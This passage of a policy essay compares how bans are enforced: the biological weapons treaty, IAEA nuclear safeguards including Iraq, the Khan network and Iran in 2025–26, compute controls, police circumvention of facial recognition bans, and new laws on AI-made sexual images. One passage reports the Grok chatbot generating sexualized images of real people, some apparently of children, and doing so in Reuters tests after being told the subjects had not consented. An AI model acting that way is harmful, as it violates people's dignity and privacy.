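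The complaint procedure has done no better. In 2022 Russia became the first state to use it, accusing Ukraine and the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. The UN said that March that it had no information about any violation. In November the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for a commission to investigate, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The article notes that an accusation does not automatically lead to an international inspection, because an investigation needs a separate decision.

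### How many states have programs now?

In its annual arms-control report, the U.S. State Department (2025) examined whether China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were complying with the treaty. It judged that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program (quoted in Radio Free Asia, *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program*, 2025). In its 2024 report, the department had also concluded that Russia has an offensive program. Its concerns about China and Iran were less definite. According to the Washington Times (2025), the department described Chinese military research with possible weapons uses and Iranian research that raised doubts about compliance. By this count, two states have programs and two more are under suspicion, while at the end of the 1980s American officials had spoken of at least ten countries.

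These are the US government's judgments about its adversaries, all of which deny them. American intelligence has been badly wrong about biological weapons before. It greatly underestimated the Soviet program in the 1980s, and in 2002 it described an active Iraqi program that did not exist. The apparent decline from ten to between two and four could partly reflect better or more cautious estimates. But nothing suggests that biological weapons have spread as widely as many commentators expected in the 1970s.

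Guthrie gives the treaty much of the credit, but there are other explanations. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, they can infect the attacker's own troops, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced the American program in 1969, before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused that decision, although it made the decision harder for a later president to reverse. The treaty also didn't restrain the Soviet Union, which expanded its program after signing. South Africa, another party, ran a smaller secret program in the 1980s.

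The treaty probably had the most effect on governments that were only mildly interested in biological weapons. No state now claims a right to them, so a government that wants them has to recruit scientists under false pretenses, disguise its factories and risk exposure by any senior employee who leaves. The Soviet Union managed this for fifteen years, but the difficulty may be enough to deter a poorer state or one unsure that the weapons would be useful.

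## Nuclear weapons: inspections of a scarce material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the form that can sustain an explosion, and raising that share takes thousands of machines. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the used fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, therefore relies on inspectors who keep count of the material. They have usually been able to account for the material governments showed them, but for decades they had little chance of finding anything hidden.

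### How safeguards work

The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. Each of these states declares all its nuclear material, gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it, and keeps running accounts of the material. Inspectors check the accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples. They leave cameras and seals in place to monitor the material between visits.

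The central calculation is much like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The error hardly matters for a few hundred sealed fuel rods, but it matters a lot in a plant that processes material in bulk. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing without showing up in the accounts, so inspectors also need the cameras and seals.

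The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges losses against a "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste in processing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of U-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent, and 75 kilograms of U-235 in uranium below that level. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is almost ready for a weapon, within three months if it is in used reactor fuel, and within a year if it needs further enrichment.

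Some critics think these amounts are far too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. The amount for plutonium would then be about 1 kilogram, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb. An experienced weapons laboratory might be able to make a bomb with that little, but a country building its first one probably couldn't.

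### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the government began a secret enrichment program. Its main method used large magnets to separate the two forms of uranium. The United States had used the same method during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so few foreign experts expected anyone to revive it.

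IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment at the same site, in buildings the inspectors did not enter. In theory the agency could demand a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had no information that would have prompted one.

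The program became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors had the same exceptional powers that helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons. An Iraqi engineer defected and described the enrichment machines to American officials. In June inspectors photographed some of the machines on trucks leaving a military site, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in July. The program had produced only a small amount of low-enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared and inspected reactor fuel, hoping to get enough for one bomb between inspections. The war stopped that project, and the inspectors did not learn of it until 1995.

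In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with the Additional Protocol, which states may choose to sign. A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, its enrichment research (even if no uranium is involved), its factories for centrifuge parts and its exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. They can visit other places at a day's notice and take swabs, which can pick up microscopic particles of uranium years after the work ended.

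More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that most enrichment plants now use. He helped Pakistan build its own plant. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold designs, parts and advice to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries.

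Intelligence agencies, not nuclear inspectors, exposed Khan's network. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program that December and handed over its documents, including a bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, but the government kept him under house arrest for years.

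Khan's network shows that people can smuggle nuclear designs as easily as they copied encryption programs. But after years of buying from the network, Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons program. It lacked the engineers to assemble thousands of delicate parts, and it depended on shipments that others could stop.

### Iran's undeclared sites

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a centrifuge plant at Natanz. Under the rules Iran then followed, a state normally had to give the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A stricter rule requires design information as soon as the government decides to build. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 but has not applied it since February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only country with significant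 nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule.

Iran also signed the Additional Protocol in 2003. It never ratified the protocol but applied it for two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021. During the second period, inspectors used their wider access to visit three undeclared sites, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. They found uranium particles produced by human activity at all three, the IAEA (2025) reported. Iran had cleared out a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian. The inspectors had some information about where to look, because Israeli agents had stolen an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018 and Israel had publicly named Turquzabad.

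In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, organized nuclear program until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) identifies Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin as parts of the program. The IAEA also found that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

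Iran rejects this account. Its Permanent Mission's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argues that the lack of evidence of diversion to military use confirms that Iran's program is peaceful. Iran has also accused the agency of reopening its inquiry into weapons work, which it closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* finds this unconvincing, because the agency must account for nuclear material however old the work is. The Association is right about that, since the inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden. But the missing material was evidence of an old program. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* notes that before the war of June 2025 the agency had "no indication" of a current, systematic one.

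### What inspectors knew in 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. At that point the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. At 60 percent, the stock contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

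Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent U-235, but 60 percent is much closer to it than the numbers suggest. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in each. Producing one significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 5,400 SWU if the feed is natural uranium and the waste still contains 0.3 percent U-235. It takes only about 62 SWU if the feed is already at 60 percent and the waste is at 20 percent. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge does roughly 1 SWU a year. Ignoring setup time, a plant with 5,400 of them would need a year starting from natural uranium and about four days starting from 60 percent. A hidden workshop with only a hundred would need about seven months starting from 60 percent. So the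 location of the 60 percent stock matters more than the condition of the large plants.

Before the attacks, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then, Iran has kept them out of every bombed site. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that Iran let them into several undamaged sites in autumn 2025, including a research reactor in Tehran. After the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, inspectors visited none of Iran's 22 declared facilities until early June, when they went to the Bushehr power plant. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

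In February 2026 the agency noticed regular traffic in satellite pictures of the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the 60 percent uranium. It believed that more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In October its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025 (quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)).

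But the agency could not tell from satellite images how much of the uranium stock had survived, where it was, or whether Iran was still enriching. It had been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since 2021, when it lost access to the workshops that made them. It also did not know the exact location of Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, because the fighting had forced it to cancel a first visit in June 2025. The inspectors could therefore no longer rule out that Iran was building a bomb, though none of this shows that it was.

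The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and Grossi judged that they had delayed Iran's ability to make a weapon "considerably." But they also ended the inspections that had measured the stock precisely. Iranian officials now treat inspectors as a source of targeting information, and a deputy foreign minister suggested that the inspectors wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the board's November meeting, the United States and three European governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors back in.

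### Why there are nine nuclear states and not 25

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that by the 1970s an American president might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four nations had them then, and nine have them now: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear testing, and his warning wasn't a neutral forecast, so we can't credit the controls with the whole difference between 25 countries and nine.

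Many of the countries that could have built a bomb in the 1960s, such as West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden, were rich and industrialized. Controls on material alone would probably not have stopped them. Most had American protection and might have risked it by building their own weapons. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, did serious research but gave up in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. Most other countries never tried to build a bomb.

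Sometimes alliances and controls worked together. In the 1970s South Korea had a secret weapons program and wanted to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States threatened to reconsider its support, and South Korea canceled the purchase. The threat worked because South Korea depended on American protection, but it also helped that the program needed a large piece of foreign equipment that another government could refuse to sell.

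Controls probably mattered most for governments that wanted a bomb but had little industry of their own, such as Libya and Iraq. They mattered less when a government was willing to accept almost any hardship. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea restricted the inspectors' access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but no other government could make North Korea stop. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and the IAEA checks only the items in those countries that are under safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

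Alliances, cost and lack of interest probably explain most of the gap between 25 and nine. Controls seem to have stopped or slowed a smaller number of countries, including some of the most aggressive. Controls deserve more credit for the absence of nuclear terrorism, which Sastry and colleagues also mention. No terrorist group could build an enrichment plant, so guarding the material is close to a complete defense.

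### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment in an appendix to their paper on compute. In both cases, an expensive industrial process turns a controllable input into something that can be useful or dangerous. They acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. This matters for enforcement because a smuggled chip, unlike the uranium in a bomb, can be reused for one training run after another until it wears out or becomes obsolete.

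Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, though uranium ore is fairly common. Advanced chips are scarce too, but factories make them by the million. A chip inspector would have to track a huge number of ordinary-looking products, while a nuclear inspector can look for 25 kilograms of one substance.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, which is that their supply is more concentrated. According to a count that Sastry and colleagues cite, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items with both civilian and military uses that the main group of nuclear exporters restricts, whereas a single company controls some steps in chip production. Khan's partners could make centrifuge parts in a Malaysian factory, but nobody could make an advanced AI chip that way. This advantage may not last, since export controls also give the countries they target a reason to develop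 their own suppliers.

Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can detect it with instruments, and traces can remain in a building for years. Chips give off no such signal and leave no comparable trace when someone removes them. But a large data center needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, such as the one Iran put inside a mountain, so it is harder to hide while it is running.

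**Civilian demand.** Power reactors need uranium too, but most use fuel with less than 5 percent U-235, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. A government that enriches to 60 percent therefore raises suspicion that it is seeking a weapon. Chips have no such dividing line, because the same hardware can be used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions. Chips also have far more buyers than reactor fuel does, and those buyers would resist restrictions that interfered with ordinary business.

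The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on fixed requirements. Better centrifuges can shrink an enrichment plant and a better bomb design can save some material, but physics sets a minimum, and no discovery will let someone make a bomb from a few grams of uranium. AI has no known minimum amount of compute, and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may affect when people get a capability, and who gets it first, more than whether they ever get it.

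Published weights are a further problem with no nuclear equivalent, because anyone who downloads a finished model can skip the training, while someone who obtains a bomb design still has to find the uranium. Inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear program, but six years after the war they had stronger rules for the next case. A regulator that missed the training of a dangerous model could also write better rules afterwards, but if the developer had already published the weights, those rules would do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

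## Facial recognition: city bans and secret police use

Facial recognition software measures the features of a face in a picture and searches a database for similar faces. Police usually run it after a crime to identify someone in a security camera still. Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watch list and sends an alert when it finds a possible match. By 2024, 21 American cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use of the technology, according to a trade association's count cited in the *Washington Post* (MacMillan, 2024). Legislators worried about mass surveillance and about errors, which a federal study had found were more common with people of color.

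A ban on police use of facial recognition is harder to enforce than nuclear controls, because nuclear inspectors can look for a scarce material. A facial recognition search takes minutes and uses software that many police forces and shops already have. Whoever enforces the ban also has to investigate the police.

### San Francisco and the bans that followed

San Francisco passed the first of these bans in May 2019. The ordinance forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information from it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*. The clause on information matters because an officer who asks a colleague in another town to run a search obtains information from the software without using it. The ordinance makes an exception for departments that receive such information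 inadvertently. It doesn't apply to businesses, private individuals or federal agencies at airports and ports, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. City departments must also report every year on the surveillance technology they use.

Other cities' bans have wider gaps. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get results from somebody else's software. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and programs run by another government body, and Boston, Alameda and Madison have similar wording. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councilman, voted for the ban under protest and told colleagues it would not stop facial recognition. In Massachusetts, Easthampton's police believed they could accept matches from other agencies but not from businesses, while Northampton's police chief thought both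 were allowed. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that Northampton's law has no exceptions and forbids officers even to spend working time on facial recognition.

Portland, Oregon, passed the widest ban that The Markup examined. It covers restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public, but exempts agencies and businesses that must use the technology to comply with another law. But no city can stop state or federal agencies from running searches. A city can only tell its own police to refuse the results, even if they might identify a murder suspect, and some legislators didn't want to do that.

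### Asking the neighbors

San Francisco and Austin barred their police from using other agencies' facial recognition results, but officers in both cities asked for them anyway. MacMillan found that San Francisco's police department had told the county's board of supervisors about five searches its officers requested in 2020 and 2021. Two officers had asked a regional intelligence center for help with robbery, assault and stabbing cases, and one of them had also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match.

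Austin's police received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches between May 2022 and January 2024, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. Most of the results came from one officer in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, whose department subscribed to Clearview AI. This American company has copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites into a searchable database. It forbids customers to share their access and was making it harder to export results, but the Leander officer could paste the pictures into an email. Some of the searches seem to have produced correct names, and at least two of the men identified were later awaiting trial.

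It isn't clear whether anyone was punished. San Francisco's police department acknowledged the requests had broken the law, but it faced no consequences from the city. Its spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined the officers. Austin's police department said only that it would review the cases. The city council said investigations were under way, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*.

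The public learned of the five requests because San Francisco requires an annual report, and of the Austin searches because a newspaper obtained emails. A less direct method would leave even less evidence. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told MacMillan that city police often sent flyers with suspects' pictures to other agencies, which might then run a search without being asked. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory." However, the director of the regional intelligence center told The Markup that it runs a facial recognition search whenever it gets an identification request. An officer who knew this could have gotten a search without asking for one, then claimed the exception for inadvertent receipt. Boudin's claim is plausible, but nobody has shown how often this happened.

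### New Orleans: live alerts from a private network

According to EPIC (2022), a privacy group, New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, after the police admitted they had hidden their use of it from the city council for years. An earlier draft would have required approval, oversight and regular reports for every surveillance system in the city. The Lens reported in *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* that the council removed those rules before the vote.

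In July 2022, at the mayor's request, the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to replace the ban with limits. Police could use facial recognition to investigate 39 types of violent crime, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). That article says a judge had to approve each use, but ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* says a police supervisor did. Officers had to send a still image to a state-run center in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Officers could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool," and the department had to report its searches to the council. The ACLU of Louisiana warned at the time that nothing in the ordinance ensured that the public would learn of violations or that there would be any remedy.

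The legal route was slow and rarely useful. Officers made 19 requests in 2023, and only one produced a match that helped investigators, according to an audit that ASIS International quotes. Several officers told the auditors they were reluctant to try again.

By then many officers were getting faster matches from Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer. It has access to about 5,000 security cameras on homes, bars, churches and other buildings. In early 2023, it used an $87,000 bequest to start adding cameras that could recognize faces from about 700 feet away. Eventually it had more than 200 of them, mostly around the French Quarter. When a camera spotted someone on Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to the phones of officers who had signed up.

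The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement that May. The cameras had contributed to dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, which nobody could verify because the city kept no count. Most of the police reports the newspaper examined did not mention facial recognition, and the department had left all of these cases out of its reports to the council.

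A stolen cellphone shows how the system worked. A detective sent Lagarde pictures of the thief from the city's own cameras. Lagarde searched his recordings for the same clothing, found clearer pictures of the man's face, and used facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective then compared the suspect's tattoos with photographs on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watch list, and a few days later a camera recognized him in the French Quarter. The police report acknowledged Lagarde's help without mentioning facial recognition. (A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video, and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerated his role.)

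Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde's alerts to a tip from a neighbor who sees a crime from her window. The ordinance partly supported this argument by letting police accept facial recognition evidence volunteered by a third party, and even request it for a specific investigation, as ASIS International explains. But the comparison doesn't fit officers who installed an app to receive continuous alerts, or a detective who supplied the pictures. It also doesn't explain why the council heard nothing. The public defender pointed out that using a private group has another advantage, because Lagarde has no duty to give defendants the evidence a police department would have to disclose.

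### After the announced pause

Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in early April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and about two months after the *Post* began requesting records. The pause first covered the district that includes the French Quarter and became citywide a few weeks later. She also announced a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong. Lagarde claimed she had earlier assured him the alerts were within policy, but according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*, she said she had not known about them.

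The pause turned off the app, but Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde told the *Post* that staff passed suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and email. According to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*, Kirkpatrick said in May that her department had used facial recognition to identify one of ten men who had escaped from the city's jail. State police and federal agencies, which the city ordinance does not bind, continued to receive alerts directly. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Kirkpatrick said in December that officers would get no live alerts until the department was "clearly within the law." Lagarde also told Michigan Public that he was still sending the department "unsolicited" tips.

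Emails suggest that police asked for some of the tips. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes police records that privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained. In November 2025, seven months after the pause, officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde so he could locate suspects. Wollenweber also reported finding no order telling officers to stop. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice was continuing in April 2026, but acknowledges he has no proof.

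In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated" her account and hoped soon to switch Project NOLA back on for the police. That could refer to ordinary video rather than facial recognition, because he had cut off officers' remote access to all his cameras in September. Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy* describes the dispute over releasing footage that led him to do so. The officers' requests to find people from photographs are stronger evidence. When Wollenweber filed a complaint about them, the department dismissed it, saying that sending a picture to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. Under that interpretation, an officer could evade almost any limit on facial recognition by having someone else run the search.

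The council has neither legalized the alerts nor done much to stop them. In 2025 two members proposed an ordinance that would have authorized live facial recognition and required quarterly reports on watch lists, matches and arrests. One of them withdrew it in August, and his campaign said it needed further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). An undated draft policy, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would let officers use the technology to locate people in some cases. It would also make them log every request, including requests to outside bodies, which would at least remove the excuse about "use." In September 2026 Bruce Reilly, a local campaigner, was still asking the council and the mayor to pause surveillance technology. He wrote in The Lens' *It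 is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) that nobody had been held accountable.

### Europe's fines against Clearview AI

European regulators acted against the supplier, Clearview. Under the EU's data protection law, a company generally needs a person's explicit consent to process facial data that identifies them, and Clearview had not asked anyone for it. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it held. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total nearly €96 million, and none of the regulators is publicly known to have collected any of it.

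Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so regulators have no local assets to seize. It called the Dutch decision unenforceable. Britain fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview appealed. A tribunal canceled the fine in 2023 because Clearview was serving foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning and sent the case back.

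That same month noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could put the managers themselves at risk, especially if they traveled to Europe, but a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act.

In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined an easier target, the national police, 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorization. The fines against Clearview itself may have helped keep the company out of the European market, even if it never paid them, but they have not removed Europeans' faces from a database that American police can search.

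### The EU's exceptions for live use

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview does. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find someone suspected of a listed crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

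An exception applies only in a country that has passed its own law allowing it. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also report each use to the national regulators. New Orleans's search for an ordinary phone thief would not qualify for an exception.

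The Act still has gaps. Its rules are looser for searches of recorded footage than for live ones, although a search made minutes later can reveal nearly as much about where somebody has been. It also does not cover systems used only for national security. The Act treats work done on behalf of the police as police work, which would make an arrangement like Project NOLA's harder to defend. Data protection law also restricts private camera owners. But regulators would still have to discover any use that the police had not reported.

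### Did the bans reduce use?

Police in San Francisco and Austin have recorded very few facial recognition searches. New York police, who face no ban, ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. San Francisco has about a tenth of New York's population, so at the same rate its police would run roughly 2,600 a year, but they reported only five in about four years.

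Such records can undercount badly. New Orleans's reports to its council included one arrest that followed from facial recognition, while Project NOLA claimed 34 more. If San Francisco's reports omitted as large a share of searches, the true figure would be about 175. This estimate is crude because it applies a ratio of arrests to a count of searches, but even 175 is a small fraction of what New York's rate would imply.

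San Francisco's police might have run far fewer searches than New York's even without a ban, because a city that votes for a ban is probably already suspicious of the technology. Rules short of a ban can also have a large effect. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that Detroit's police made 100 searches in 2023 and only nine in 2025, after lawsuits over wrongful arrests led to a settlement and stricter rules. Public opposition alone has stopped some projects. Stanley writes that Chicago and Detroit both bought live systems and never turned them on.

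The bans probably reduced use, mainly by stopping police departments from buying the software or making it part of routine work. Purchases need contracts and budgets that a council can see. An officer without the software has to ask someone in another agency for a favor, which is slow and leaves emails behind, so few officers will do it for a minor case. In New Orleans, Project NOLA removed these obstacles by charging the city nothing and sending matches straight to officers' phones.

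## AI-made sexual images: bans on tools anyone can run

A nudification tool uses AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look naked. Other image generators can depict a real person in sexual scenes, or produce sexual images of children. A ban on these tools applies to anyone with a computer, whereas a city that bans facial recognition mainly has to monitor its own police department. Some of the software is free to download. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all passed laws against AI-made sexual images since 2025, and a scandal at one large company sped up several of them.

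### The Grok episode

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image generator to its chatbot, Grok, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Musk also owns the social network X, where users can address Grok in public posts. Around the end of December, many of them began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* describes nude images and pictures of women and children in bikinis or sexual poses.

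Early reports described thousands of images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It scaled up from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women among 4.4 million posted over nine days. These estimates amount to 65 and 41 percent of the images posted, so the count depends heavily on what is considered sexualized. Neither estimate measures how many images depicted a real person who had not consented.

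Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. The regulator could fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, and in extreme cases ask a court to block the site, according to The Independent's *Creating non-consensual sexual images to become illegal amid Grok AI backlash*. But Ofcom had authority only because Grok operated inside a social network. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that a standalone chatbot might have been entirely outside Ofcom's powers, a gap the government promised in February to close.

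X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On January 14, 2026, xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing in places where that was illegal. Far fewer sexualized images then appeared publicly, but the safeguards were still weak. Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month.

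### What each law forbids

The new laws apply to different stages, from supplying the tool to sharing the result. The table covers images of adults.

| Law | Tool | Making an image | Possessing an image | Sharing an image | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, from December 2, 2026 | Banned if meant for this purpose or lacking adequate safeguards | Banned for professional users of AI | Not covered | Not covered | Suppliers and professional users |
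| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | A crime; platforms must remove images on request | People who post, and platforms |
| Creation offense, England and Wales, from February 6, 2026 | Not covered | A crime, as is asking someone else to do it | Not covered | Covered by an earlier law | Individuals |
| UK generator offense, 2026 | A crime to make, adapt, supply or offer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Makers and suppliers of tools |

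**The EU** goes furthest in regulating the technology. National governments and the European Parliament each added a version of the ban to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal, which had not included one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then wrote the ban into the AI Act.

A supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. Like the ban on biological weapons, this test depends on purpose. A supplier of a general-purpose generator also breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and if the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art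 and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The rule on adults covers only realistic depictions, not cartoons, and it does not stop developers from improving image generation in general.

Companies will argue about what is adequate, but the definition avoids banning every image generator. The AI Act also leaves a gap for private individuals, because its definition of a "deployer," the person or organization that uses a system, excludes purely personal, non-professional use. National criminal law therefore has to deal with a teenager who makes an image of a classmate at home. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize publishing such images if they are likely to cause serious harm, but it does not require them to criminalize making the images in private.

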